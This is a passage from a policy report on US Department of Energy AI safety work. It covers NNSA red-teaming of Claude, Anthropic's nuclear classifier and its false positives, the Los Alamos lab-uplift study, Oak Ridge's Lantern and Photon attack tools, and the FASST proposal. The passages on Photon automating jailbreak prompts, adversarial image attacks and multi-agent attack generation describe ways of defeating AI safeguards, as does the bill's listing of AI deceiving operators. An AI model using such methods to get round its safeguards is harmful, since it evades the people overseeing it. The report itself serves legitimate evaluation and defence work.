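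All these calculations assume that the test prompts were new to the classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. Developers normally set aside some examples for the final test, since a system tends to do better on material similar to what they used to tune it. Anthropic did not say whether it had done so. If the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts, the classifier would probably do somewhat worse on unfamiliar conversations than these figures suggest.

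### Real conversations

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, but hardly any real conversations are, which greatly affects how useful a flag is. Suppose the classifier screens 10,000 conversations on nuclear subjects, ten of which are concerning. (These numbers are invented, since Anthropic has not published the real ones.) At its tested detection rate, it would catch nine or ten of them. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate, and the test could not have ruled out any of the rates below with much confidence.

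| False-positive rate | False alarms among 9,990 benign conversations | Share of all flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10 | About 49% |
| 1% | About 100 | About 9% |
| 3.7% | About 370 | About 2.5% |

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, reviewers would have to check ten or eleven harmless conversations for each concerning one. On Anthropic's test set, which had a very different mix of conversations, more than 99 percent of flags would have been genuine at the same rate. Reviewers would have much more to check if the classifier also wrongly flagged conversations unrelated to nuclear matters. A 1 percent rate across ten million ordinary conversations would produce 100,000 false flags. The classifier presumably makes far fewer mistakes on recipes than on reactor physics, but Anthropic has published no figure for this.

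By August 2025 Anthropic had deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Anthropic did not disclose the percentage, and the classifier can catch concerning conversations only in the traffic it checks. If it checked a tenth of the traffic, for example, it would catch at most about a tenth of the concerning conversations, even if it detected every one it checked.

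The classifier soon produced false positives in real use. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations with Claude that were only about current affairs. Anthropic used a process it calls hierarchical summarization to review several flagged conversations together, and the added context showed that these were harmless.

A second check of this kind can make a mediocre false-positive rate tolerable. In the invented example above, if it cleared 95 of the 100 false alarms and kept all the real ones, about two thirds of the remaining flags would be genuine. It might also clear some conversations that are concerning. Anthropic did not publish how many flags the second check removed or how often it was wrong, so outsiders cannot tell how well the two systems work together. The episode undercuts Anthropic's suggestion, based on the synthetic test,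 that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. To its credit, the company reported the problem in the same document.

Anthropic also reported that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of its own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than a test in which the participants know about the classifier. But the company has not described a case in which the classifier caught an outsider trying to develop a weapon. Such people are rare, so there may have been none to catch. The detection rate in real use is also very hard to measure, because nobody normally learns about the conversations that the classifier misses.

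### Could Claude have helped anyone?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks the project proves very little. Matthew Gault reported her criticism in Wired in October 2025 (Gault (2025), in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*). According to the AI Now Institute, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and security theater. She argues that a large language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it had none to reveal, and a classifier to guard them is pointless.

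Khlaaf is right that the classifier's scores are not evidence that Claude was dangerous. A classifier could recognize questions about bombs perfectly even if the model couldn't answer any of them. Similarly, if NNSA's experts got nothing useful out of Claude in red teaming, that may have been because its safeguards worked or because it had no useful information to give, and Anthropic would deserve credit only in the first case.

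Her premise about training data is more doubtful. Morland had no access to secret documents, and neither did John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. Zhang and Henderson recount that the government classified Phillips's work and made it illegal to distribute. If a student could produce classified material from public sources, a model might too, even if its training data contained no secrets.

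The argument from training data also weakens as models get better at reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes improved capabilities for novel mathematical and scientific reasoning. In the card's biology and chemistry tests, however, reviewers found that the model rarely produced novel ideas and that some of the quantities it gave with confidence were guesses. No public evidence settles whether nuclear design is easier or harder for it than biology.

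But Phillips concluded that his design showed the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium, which helps Khlaaf's side. A person with a good design still can't build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, and a chatbot can't supply either. Even a model that revealed real secrets might therefore add little to the danger from an amateur, though it could matter more to a government or a well-funded group that already had the material.

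Anthropic defends the work as a precaution, saying that it watches Claude's nuclear knowledge closely because models are becoming more capable. That would justify building the classifier early even if the Claude of 2025 posed no risk. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the tool is pointless, since starting from nothing after a dangerous model had appeared would be slow. It does not answer Khlaaf's complaint that the public has seen no evidence of a present danger. Commenting on the wider debate in November 2026, she again separated real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and pointed to the rigorous methods already used in risk assessment, according to the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*.

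### What remains secret

NNSA's findings could largely settle this disagreement, but neither NNSA nor Anthropic publishes them. The public does not know whether the red teamers got anything beyond textbook physics from Claude, whether newer versions did better than older ones, or how much the safeguards helped. NNSA later helped build a classifier, but this is only weak evidence that it found something alarming, because an agency responsible for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons might well want one as a precaution.

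Anthropic does not know everything NNSA found, either. To protect sensitive nuclear information, NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its threshold for stronger protections covered all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company could examine its own biology experiments, but for nuclear weapons it had to trust a government summary whose basis it could not check. It applied the stronger protections to Opus 4, citing mainly biology results.

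The list of indicators also remains unpublished, which makes sense because it could help people avoid detection. Whether NNSA could safely publish its overall conclusion is less clear. A statement that Claude gave no meaningful help would reassure the public and seems to reveal little. But if NNSA announced every good result, its silence about a later model would suggest that the model was worth investigating. DOE's policy of not commenting on possibly secret material is meant to prevent such signals.

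The Opus 4 card contains some evidence on how the departments' work fits together. Anthropic ran no specific chemical tests of its own at the time and drew on analyses by Commerce's CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. It relied on DOE's NNSA for nuclear and radiological risks. This division of work in 2025 largely matched what the two departments had agreed the year before, and there is no sign in the card that they duplicated each other's work.

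The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on chemical, biological and autonomy risks, but none on nuclear or radiological ones. Anthropic's weapons thresholds, now called CB-1 and CB-2, cover only chemical and biological weapons. NNSA may have stopped testing Claude, or Anthropic may no longer have considered nuclear risk important enough for its own section. Anthropic may also have decided to report on it elsewhere or not at all. The earlier card had only one paragraph on the subject and no results, so the omission is poor evidence about whether the tests continued.

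### Other developers

Anthropic promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, as a blueprint that any of them could use in partnership with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

No other developer appears to have announced that it adopted Anthropic's nuclear classifier. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a program in which member companies develop a shared understanding of nuclear threats, tests and safeguards. Its concerns include weapon design and attacks on facilities that process nuclear or radiological materials. The only news item listed there is Axios' report on the classifier, and the forum names no company that has adopted it. Companies may have done so quietly, since the forum publishes material from the program only after careful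 review by experts. There is similarly little public information on whether NNSA has run classified tests of other companies' models as it did with Claude.

Copying the classifier may also be harder than the spokesperson suggested. Building a spam-style filter is ordinary engineering for a large AI company, but NNSA supplied the indicators and the people who checked the results. Each new partner would need some of those people's time and, if it wanted its own model red teamed, a secure place to run it. A company with an unusual product, such as a model for nuclear engineers, would need a different balance between caution and helpfulness, which NNSA would have to help find.

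The approach also works only if whoever hosts the model runs the classifier. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without a filter. Zhang and Henderson think the law might therefore treat such models differently. They argue that if a user can retrieve secret information from the published weights, the weights themselves may be "born secret", whereas with a closed model that has effective filters, perhaps only the outputs would be. They want the government to tell developers when a model's abilities raise this question and to set up a clear procedure for having such models tested. They think informal conversations might be enough for a few large companies, but not for the smaller developers who will build comparable models later. DOE would be an obvious agency to run the procedure, because it already decides what counts as Restricted Data.

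### The 2026 dispute with the administration

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Negotiations had failed, and according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute*, Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's proposed wording would let the military disregard those safeguards "at will". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no firm doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with it. NNSA's testing was not part of the dispute, although the Washington Post reported that the dispute reached a crisis over a hypothetical nuclear attack and whether the military could use Claude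 to help shoot down an incoming missile.

DOE had more at stake than the tests because it was also Anthropic's customer and partner. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) noted that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 employees, and that Lawrence Berkeley used it too. Anthropic had also joined DOE's Genesis Mission. An order aimed at the company's customers could therefore easily affect DOE's testing of its models.

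Reports differed on how quickly DOE had to stop using Anthropic's technology. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop at once and that only the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) described the six months as applying to agencies in general. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", as the President had directed. The spokesperson did not mention the red teaming or the classifier, and neither DOE nor Anthropic appears to have announced how the review ended.

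DOE could have argued that the order did not cover the tests, because testing a model for danger is different from using it for government work. It could also have read the order's term "uses" to include running Claude in a secure environment for any purpose. The partnership was voluntary, and either side could have let it lapse without an announcement.

The classifier was less exposed. Anthropic needs no federal contract to run it on its own traffic, and had received NNSA's indicators before August 2025. Without NNSA, though, the company would have nobody with the necessary clearances to tell it whether those indicators were still adequate for a more capable model. It could still measure how often the classifier flagged harmless conversations, but it would be relying on old advice about which conversations were dangerous.

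## Laboratory tests and safety research outside the nuclear field

NNSA keeps the results of its tests on Claude secret, but DOE's laboratories publish much more about their AI work in other fields. Some of this work tests whether a company's model could help someone do harm, as NNSA's red teaming did. Much of the rest tests whether AI is reliable enough for scientists and government agencies to use, or how easily an adversary could fool it. The laboratories have published less on why models behave as they do.

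### The Los Alamos biology study

On July 10, 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of how much a chatbot helps people with hands-on work in a biology laboratory. OpenAI had previously used only written tasks, which don't show whether someone who can describe a laboratory procedure can also carry it out. With those tasks, it had found that GPT-4 gave a "mild uplift" in information that could help create a biological threat.

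OpenAI (2024) planned to have both experts and novices attempt safe, standard procedures, such as putting foreign genetic material into an organism or growing cells, as stand-ins for more dangerous ones. Participants would be able to talk to GPT-4o and show it their equipment through a camera. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) mentioned only experts in describing the design, while Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) described an unskilled person getting *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin.

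Both partners presented the study as part of the laboratories' work under Executive Order 14110. They announced it six weeks before DOE and Commerce agreed on how to divide the work. That agreement left Los Alamos free to continue.

The full results appeared in December 2025 in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The study was smaller than the one OpenAI had announced, with no experts and no camera or voice in the final version. The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five to use the internet without AI.

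Everyone received the same equipment, materials and three-day task. They had to put a small loop of DNA into *E. coli*, grow the bacteria, trigger them to make proinsulin (the precursor of insulin) and prepare a sample. The researchers then used a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, to check the sample for proinsulin. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

| Result | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only | Chance of at least this big a lead if ChatGPT made no difference |
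|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 26% |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 50% |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 50% |

The last column comes from counting combinations. Four of the ten participants finished on their first attempt. There are 210 ways to choose four people from ten, and 55 of them include at least three people from the ChatGPT group, so chance alone would produce a lead this big about 26 percent of the time. With groups of five, ChatGPT users would have needed a lead such as five finishers to one to bring that figure below 5 percent.

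The pilot is therefore very weak evidence that ChatGPT helped. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants for statistical significance and conclude only that their results are consistent with uplift. Five months earlier, Los Alamos National Laboratory had made a somewhat stronger claim in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), which gave no numbers but said the findings showed ways AI can uplift novices' skills.

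The groups differed most on the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria to the right density and trigger protein production. Three of the five ChatGPT users managed this on the first attempt, compared with one of the four internet users who had got that far. An expert offered help when participants were stuck, for example with writing another prompt. This let the researchers observe more of the procedure, but it also makes successes harder to attribute to ChatGPT or the internet.

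The researchers had tried video and voice in an early version. Volunteers found the interface distracting and mostly relied on text, and the model often told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. These false instructions seemed to stop with o1, although its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that developers could hinder misuse by having models refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment. But such refusals would also frustrate students and working biologists, and a determined person could look for the equipment's manual.

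### How to measure practical skill

The pilot's main contribution is its advice on designing the next study. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that a good test task must above all be safe, even when a novice does it wrong. It should also be so hard that almost nobody can finish it without AI, because otherwise there is little room for AI to help. Their own task was too easy, since three of the five people without ChatGPT finished it. They recommend making an ordinary procedure harder, for example by limiting the time.

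They would also split the procedure into independent parts, so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next. The pilot didn't do this. Only one internet user reached the third day on the first attempt, so the researchers learned almost nothing about how that group would have handled the last step.

Their advice on statistics is more questionable. They argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation for significance tests to make sense, and that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather record in detail where people make mistakes. Such records are valuable, but developers have to make yes-or-no decisions about releases and safeguards, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.

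They suggest setting the size of the group using AI by dividing one by the probability that an attacker would give up after a recent failure. If that probability is 1 percent, the group should have about 100 people, which they reason would be enough to detect uplift that occurs about 1 percent of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of including at least one such success. Without a comparison group, nobody could tell whether that person had needed the AI.

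Such studies take weeks to months, so testers can't run one for every new model. By the time Los Alamos published its results, OpenAI had already released models more capable than o1. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large studies, perhaps through a consortium, and turning the points where AI made a difference into quick simulated tests to run on each new model.

Los Alamos contributed biologists, a working laboratory and a review board for research on people. None of these depends on nuclear secrets, and groups outside DOE can do similar work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* discusses a larger randomized trial, in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant advantage in completing all three core tasks. The models may have helped modestly with individual tasks. In Anthropic's biological planning trial, people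 who only had to write a plan did far better with Claude than without it. The two trials used different models and tasks, but their results suggest that written tests can overstate how much AI helps in the laboratory.

There is less public information about the Los Alamos team's AI risk group. When the laboratory announced the study, it had recently set up the AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group (AIRTAG) to study the benefits and risks of AI and promote its secure use. OpenAI's announcement gave the group a slightly different name and credited it with leading the study. Nick Generous, who spoke for the work in 2024, was listed under the laboratory's National Security AI Office by late 2025. Writing from that office, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argued in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that existing US defense programs cannot preserve national security on their own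 as AI advances. Los Alamos does not appear to have announced whether the office replaced AIRTAG.

### Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a science laboratory in Tennessee, opened its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023. CAISER is separate from the Commerce Department's similarly named CAISI. According to the laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research*, the center started with cybersecurity, biometrics, nuclear nonproliferation and geospatial intelligence, which includes analyzing satellite images.

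The center studies how adversaries attack AI systems. An attacker might secretly add misleading examples to a model's training data, or put a few pieces of tape on a stop sign so that a car's autopilot doesn't recognize it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems* describes a meeting where staff also discussed face recognition and ways to influence a language model without access to its algorithm.

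NNSA tested whether Claude could help an attacker, while Oak Ridge mostly studies whether an attacker could defeat an AI system that others rely on. For example, a face-recognition system can't help anyone design a weapon, but it is a security problem if people can fool it. The center therefore partners mainly with agencies that use AI, not companies that develop frontier models. The Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security were partners from the beginning, and GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* also lists DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, as a partner. The center now also tests AI for drones and cyber defense, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

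Its tool Lantern helps a user design a single attack by hand. Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lantern* that academic researchers usually run an attack on thousands of images and report how often it works. A real attacker may need to alter only one image, and can keep adjusting it until it fools the model without a person noticing the change. In Lantern, the user chooses a model, an image and an attack, marks the part of the image that the attack may change, and sees the result immediately.

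One of the attacks, projected gradient descent, calculates how to change each pixel to push the model toward the wrong answer, makes a small change and repeats, while keeping the total change below a limit called epsilon. A larger epsilon makes the attack stronger but easier to see. In a face-recognition example, Young and colleagues found that the changes became obvious when epsilon was above 0.1, and that adjusting other settings made the attack much less visible.

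In their other example, they tried to make a model mistake a minivan for a sports car by changing only the area around the bumper. They call the attack successful but write that the model classified the altered picture as a minivan, which is presumably an error in the article. Neither example includes a success rate. This fits Lantern's purpose, but the article therefore demonstrates a convenient tool without measuring how vulnerable any system is. Edmon Begoli, the center's director, told GovCIO that Lantern would help researchers understand attacks on critical infrastructure, a use very different from the published examples.

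Photon, a later tool, runs on Frontier, one of Oak Ridge's supercomputers, and automates the search for attacks on AI models. It starts with published attacks, refines those that work and keeps looking for new weaknesses. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* reports an hourly rate of 60,000 jailbreak prompts, which are inputs meant to get around a model's restrictions. It also reports that Photon kept 1,920 graphics processors more than 95 percent busy. If both figures describe the same run, each processor handled an average of one prompt about every two minutes, so the speed comes from using so many processors at once.

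Oak Ridge did not report how many of those prompts worked or which models it attacked. A high prompt count is useful only if testers can tell harmful answers from harmless ones, which takes expert judgment in specialized fields. Still, few testers have a machine like Frontier. CAISI could not afford one but can ask DOE for computing time, so CAISI and DOE could complement each other on work like Photon.

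### Models as research assistants

The laboratories also test models because their scientists want to use them. A chemist who asks a model to design an experiment needs to know how often the model is wrong, whether or not it is dangerous. Argonne, near Chicago, has published a detailed method for measuring this in *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025). *EAIRA* divides research into seven tasks, from framing a question and searching the literature to analyzing data and writing the report, and combines four ways of testing a model on them. Two of its authors, Evan Antoniuk and Bhavya Kailkhura, work at Lawrence Livermore.

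Multiple-choice questions are the quickest test and show how broad a model's knowledge is. Open-response problems, such as writing code for a scientific calculation, test its reasoning in more depth but are harder to grade. In what Argonne calls lab-style experiments, researchers work through a real problem with the model and analyze its answers closely. In field-style experiments, more than 100 researchers do the same with their own problems, and software summarizes their judgments of the model.

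The last two methods are the most original part of the work, and they depend on practicing scientists who can both set hard problems and judge the answers. DOE has plenty of these scientists, while CAISI would struggle to assemble such a group from its own staff. But using realistic problems makes comparisons less exact. If participants bring different problems to each session, a newer model may score better because its problems were easier. Some of the problems have no known solution, so even an expert may be unable to tell whether an answer is right.

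Argonne's method includes a test of chemical risks, so it partly overlaps with danger testing. Argonne researchers have since turned to attacks on scientific AI, which could lead to false findings or unsafe advice. In *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026), Saket Chaturvedi, Joshua Bergerson and Tanwi Mallick propose having several AI agents produce test attacks together. One agent would supply scientific knowledge, another would write the attack, and others would improve it and check the results on several language models. Human experts would help identify realistic weaknesses.

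Argonne National Laboratory's *Making LLMs Safer for Scientific Applications* proposes three layers of defense: continuous automated attacks, protection for messages between agents, and controls at the system's boundary. The team was still building a prototype when it presented the work in June 2026. The design is sensible, but until the team publishes test results, it is unclear whether using several models finds more weaknesses than using one. Language models may also share blind spots, which would make having several of them check the attacks less helpful than it seems.

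Other laboratories work on related questions. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025), from Sandia, presents a scheme for describing and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Oak Ridge supplied computing time for *SciTrust 2.0* (2025), a framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of language models in science. Pacific Northwest researchers studied the tradeoffs of using AI "co-scientists" to characterize proteins in *Federation Is Nearly Free, Reasoning Is Not* (2026). This work is much more open than NNSA's testing, and it supports DOE's claim to know how to evaluate AI for science. It lends less support to a claim to know how to evaluate frontier models for danger, because a model can be an unreliable research assistant and still give a malicious user the one piece of help they need.

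### Why models behave as they do

A test can reveal that a model gives wrong or dangerous answers without explaining why. Interpretability researchers look for the explanation inside the model, for example by tracing which parts of its network produce a particular answer. Lantern and EAIRA don't do this. Projected gradient descent uses a model's internal calculations to find an input that fools it, which exposes a weakness but doesn't explain how the model reaches its decisions in general. Romero-Severson and colleagues want to study the mechanisms of uplift, but by this they mean how people use the model and what mistakes those people make.

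Begoli told GovCIO that Lantern and Photon would give insight into how models make decisions, but admitted that researchers "still don't fully understand" this. The laboratories are well equipped to study the problem because they can examine the internals of open-weight models and have some of the world's largest computers. They may be doing more of this research than is apparent from their best-known AI projects, but they base their public claims of expertise much more on testing.

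Harriet Kung, then acting director of DOE's Office of Science, told GovCIO that it was very important to try to understand how private companies' models work. She then described giving companies well-curated data to train and validate new models. That could produce better tools for scientists, but it wouldn't explain why existing models behave as they do.

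## The FASST proposal of 2024

In 2024 DOE proposed building its own large AI models under a plan called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Its researchers could then have studied systems whose training they controlled, and DOE would have become a developer of advanced AI as well as a tester. FASST was mainly for science, but the Senate bill to authorize it would also have given DOE a broad role in evaluating AI risks.

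### What DOE proposed

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST in May 2024 at an AI exhibition in Washington, where he imagined a counterpart to ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". According to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*, Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, expected FASST to take on problems that private companies would not or could not pay to solve. She had in mind scientific discovery and DOE's national security work, not chatbots that write essays or recommend trips.

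Rick Stevens, who headed computing at Argonne and helped design FASST, thought the government was falling behind. In a talk to a DOE advisory committee, described in AIP's *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), he said American companies led the world in commercial AI while the government invested too little in AI that was neither commercial nor military. He said the companies he had spoken to were interested in building models for science but couldn't afford it.

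On July 16, 2024, DOE published a four-part roadmap. The department would prepare data from its experimental facilities, some of it classified, for training AI models. It would also build new energy-efficient supercomputers, develop "safe, secure, and trustworthy" models, and apply them to problems such as battery materials, the power grid and fusion.

Stevens gave 11 examples of models that DOE might build, from particle physics to the grid, and suggested that another model might combine their output. He estimated that each model would need about 100 people to develop and evaluate, and that DOE would need some 2,000 more staff in all. Building the models could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale supercomputers, which can each do a billion billion calculations a second, so DOE would need more machines for other scientists to keep using those two.

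### Safety in the plan

The part of FASST with safety in its title was mostly about building models. *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security* (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, 2024) quotes DOE's description of it, in which frontier-class models learn "the languages of physics, chemistry, and biology" and speed up discovery. DOE then adds that developing these models would give insight into how large AI systems behave, which would help people predict and manage unexpected behavior. *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science, Security* (DOE, 2024) mentions this benefit in one sentence, after batteries, the grid and fusion. The announcement does not propose a specific safety test or describe what DOE would do if a model proved dangerous.

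The idea behind that sentence is reasonable, because researchers who train a model can change its data or size and see what happens, which outside testers usually can't do. For example, they could train one version with papers on uranium enrichment and one without, then compare how well each answers questions about weapons. But a model trained on particle collisions is very different from a general chatbot, so what DOE learned from the first might not apply to the second.

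FASST also covered national security. DOE could train models on classified data, perhaps to help modernize the nuclear stockpile. Divyansh Kaushik, of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies, warned Axios that keeping all such models at DOE could give an adversary "a single point of attack" for extracting secrets. Besides testing other developers' models for danger, DOE would have had to protect its own from theft.

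NNSA was already red teaming models under President Biden's executive order. Officials presented this work as part of FASST's effort on trustworthy AI, but it did not depend on the new program. FASST's new safety work was mainly research on DOE's own models.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

On July 10, 2024, Senators Joe Manchin, an independent from West Virginia, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), which went further on risk than DOE's announcement had. The bill would have required DOE to establish FASST within 180 days and put at least eight AI research centers in national laboratories. Manchin argued that using existing laboratories would save money and time, according to Utility Dive.

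The bill also called for a "comprehensive program to evaluate and mitigate safety and security risks" from AI. DOE would have had to draw up a taxonomy covering at least seven AI abilities. Several, such as generating classified information or helping to produce nuclear weapons information, were close to DOE's existing work. Others went well beyond it, including writing dangerous malware, undermining public trust, deceiving a human operator and acting autonomously against people's intentions. A separate provision required research on alignment, which the bill defined as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions.

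This would have given DOE a statutory role in evaluating AI risks far outside the nuclear field, and that role would have survived President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order in January 2025. But the bill did not require any company to hand over a model, set a deadline for testing one or give DOE power to stop a release. It left the contents of the risk program largely to the Secretary of Energy, apart from the taxonomy and an annual report to Congress.

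The bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. Each center would have received at least $30 million a year, so eight centers would have received at least $240 million a year. At least another tenth of the money would have gone to education and training. The bill reserved no amount for the risk program. One percent of the annual funding would have been $24 million, more than twice CAISI's present budget, but DOE could have spent much less on the program.

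An authorization only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money in a separate appropriations law. The sums that officials and lawmakers proposed in 2024 varied widely:

| Proposal | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DOE's budget request for fiscal year 2025 | $455 million for AI-related projects | A request to Congress |
| Senate bill as introduced | $2.4 billion a year for five years | The energy committee's rewrite dropped it |
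| Senate appropriators' bill | A new $100 million line for AI and machine learning | The appropriations committee approved it |
| House version of the Department of Energy AI Act | $300 million a year, 2025–2030 | The bill lapsed |

DOE's request was 53 percent more than it had spent in fiscal year 2023, but less than a fifth of the yearly sum in the Senate bill. Kaushik thought the work might take tens of billions of dollars over five years, so even the Senate bill might not have provided enough. The appropriators' figure comes from the Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024), which reports that they also expressed support for FASST. The House bill's figure comes from AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

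On November 21, 2024, the Senate energy committee reported a rewritten Department of Energy AI Act that dropped the $2.4 billion and the guaranteed funding for each center, and specified no other amount. The committee kept the risk program and added two items to the taxonomy: vulnerability to data theft or tampering by hackers, and any other emerging risk the Secretary identified. It also told DOE to consider using existing public and private resources.

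### The request for information

On September 12, 2024, the Department of Energy asked the public how it should carry out FASST. Only one of the 16 numbered questions was about red teaming and safety tests, particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Another was about how to weigh the benefits of releasing scientific models openly against national security. The rest dealt mainly with data, computing, applications, staff and partnerships.

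Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, proposed in their answer that DOE decide which model abilities could lead to a pandemic and set measurable danger thresholds before testing a model. DOE would then run repeatable tests before the model's release and apply protections according to how far it exceeded a threshold. The protections could range from limiting access to stopping development.

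Setting thresholds in advance would be especially important for DOE's own models. After spending months of supercomputer time on a model, a laboratory would have a strong reason to decide that a worrying result was acceptable. Hanke and colleagues wanted a formal process for weighing risks and benefits before DOE let anyone use its resources to build a model likely to create pandemic-level risks. They also said that if DOE allowed such a model, it should not release the weights.

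They also warned that testing can itself create dangers. A model's answers could guide an attacker, and a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to look harmless. They advised against checking a model's most dangerous biological designs in a laboratory. Researchers could instead test whether a model can make a harmless pathogen spread more easily, much as Los Alamos used safe procedures in its study with OpenAI. Few people have the expertise to judge such tests, which is a good reason to involve DOE's laboratories.

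Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, wanted FASST's models and data to be public by default and the open-source community to help with red teaming. This would let many more people look for flaws, but DOE could not take back a dangerous model once people had downloaded it. Hanke and colleagues at Johns Hopkins also supported open sharing of most biological data, but wanted to restrict a small part of it, such as data on how potential pandemic pathogens spread or evade immunity. Mozilla asked only for unclassified datasets to be open, but much of this sensitive biological data may be unclassified.

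The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) urged DOE to test for misuse and also for failures that can occur without a malicious user. It recommended working with CAISI and with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to adapt safety testing to DOE's needs. DOE could then have used their general methods and concentrated on the fields where it had special expertise.

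### Should a tester build its own models?

The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge argued in its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) that expertise gained through FASST would let the government check and monitor AI models independently. It also argued that public computers and models would serve valuable research that companies neglect because it brings little profit. A government that relies entirely on companies for models, computers and technical staff may struggle to question what those companies tell it. With its own systems, DOE could keep experts in practice and try new tests without a developer's permission.

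But DOE didn't need to train a frontier model to get many of these benefits. Its researchers could already download open-weight models, examine their internals and train them further. Testing a finished model also takes far less computing than training a comparable one. And even if DOE owned a good scientific model, it would still need a company's cooperation to find out what that company's unreleased models could do.

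Glenn Lockwood, a former DOE laboratory employee who had moved to the AI infrastructure industry, doubted that DOE could keep up. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, Lockwood (2024) noted that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 54 days to train on Meta's machine. Lockwood estimated that training it on Frontier, Oak Ridge's exascale supercomputer, would occupy the whole machine for at least three to six months without interruption. A model with a trillion parameters would take at least twice as long, so Frontier might be unavailable for other science for six months to a year.

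Lockwood also thought DOE was confusing two kinds of model. Its experts talked about trillion-parameter models but supported their case with scientific models that had a few billion parameters and took only hours to train. Lockwood advised DOE to build small models using its scientific data and synthetic data from companies' frontier models. This would be much cheaper and might work well for science. But DOE would then depend on the companies' models to make its own, which would weaken the argument that FASST would make it an independent judge of frontier AI.

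FASST faced obstacles besides funding. Lockwood pointed out that AI companies had plenty of money and little obvious reason to work with DOE, whose purchasing was slow. DOE sought bids for the Frontier supercomputer in 2018, and the machine first appeared in the world rankings in 2022. Lockwood wanted DOE to explain how it would help the companies achieve their own goals. DOE could help them test models for nuclear risks, as NNSA's work with Anthropic showed, but it had no comparable advantage in training general-purpose models.

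The software industry association SIIA (2024) supported both FASST and the bill but thought DOE could not reach the planned scale without commercial computing. It recommended using several cloud providers and expanding their capacity for classified work. Some of its members could gain from such contracts. SIIA also said that many and perhaps all foundation models were available only in commercial clouds because of restrictions on government clouds. If so, more government supercomputers would not have been enough for DOE to test those models on classified questions.

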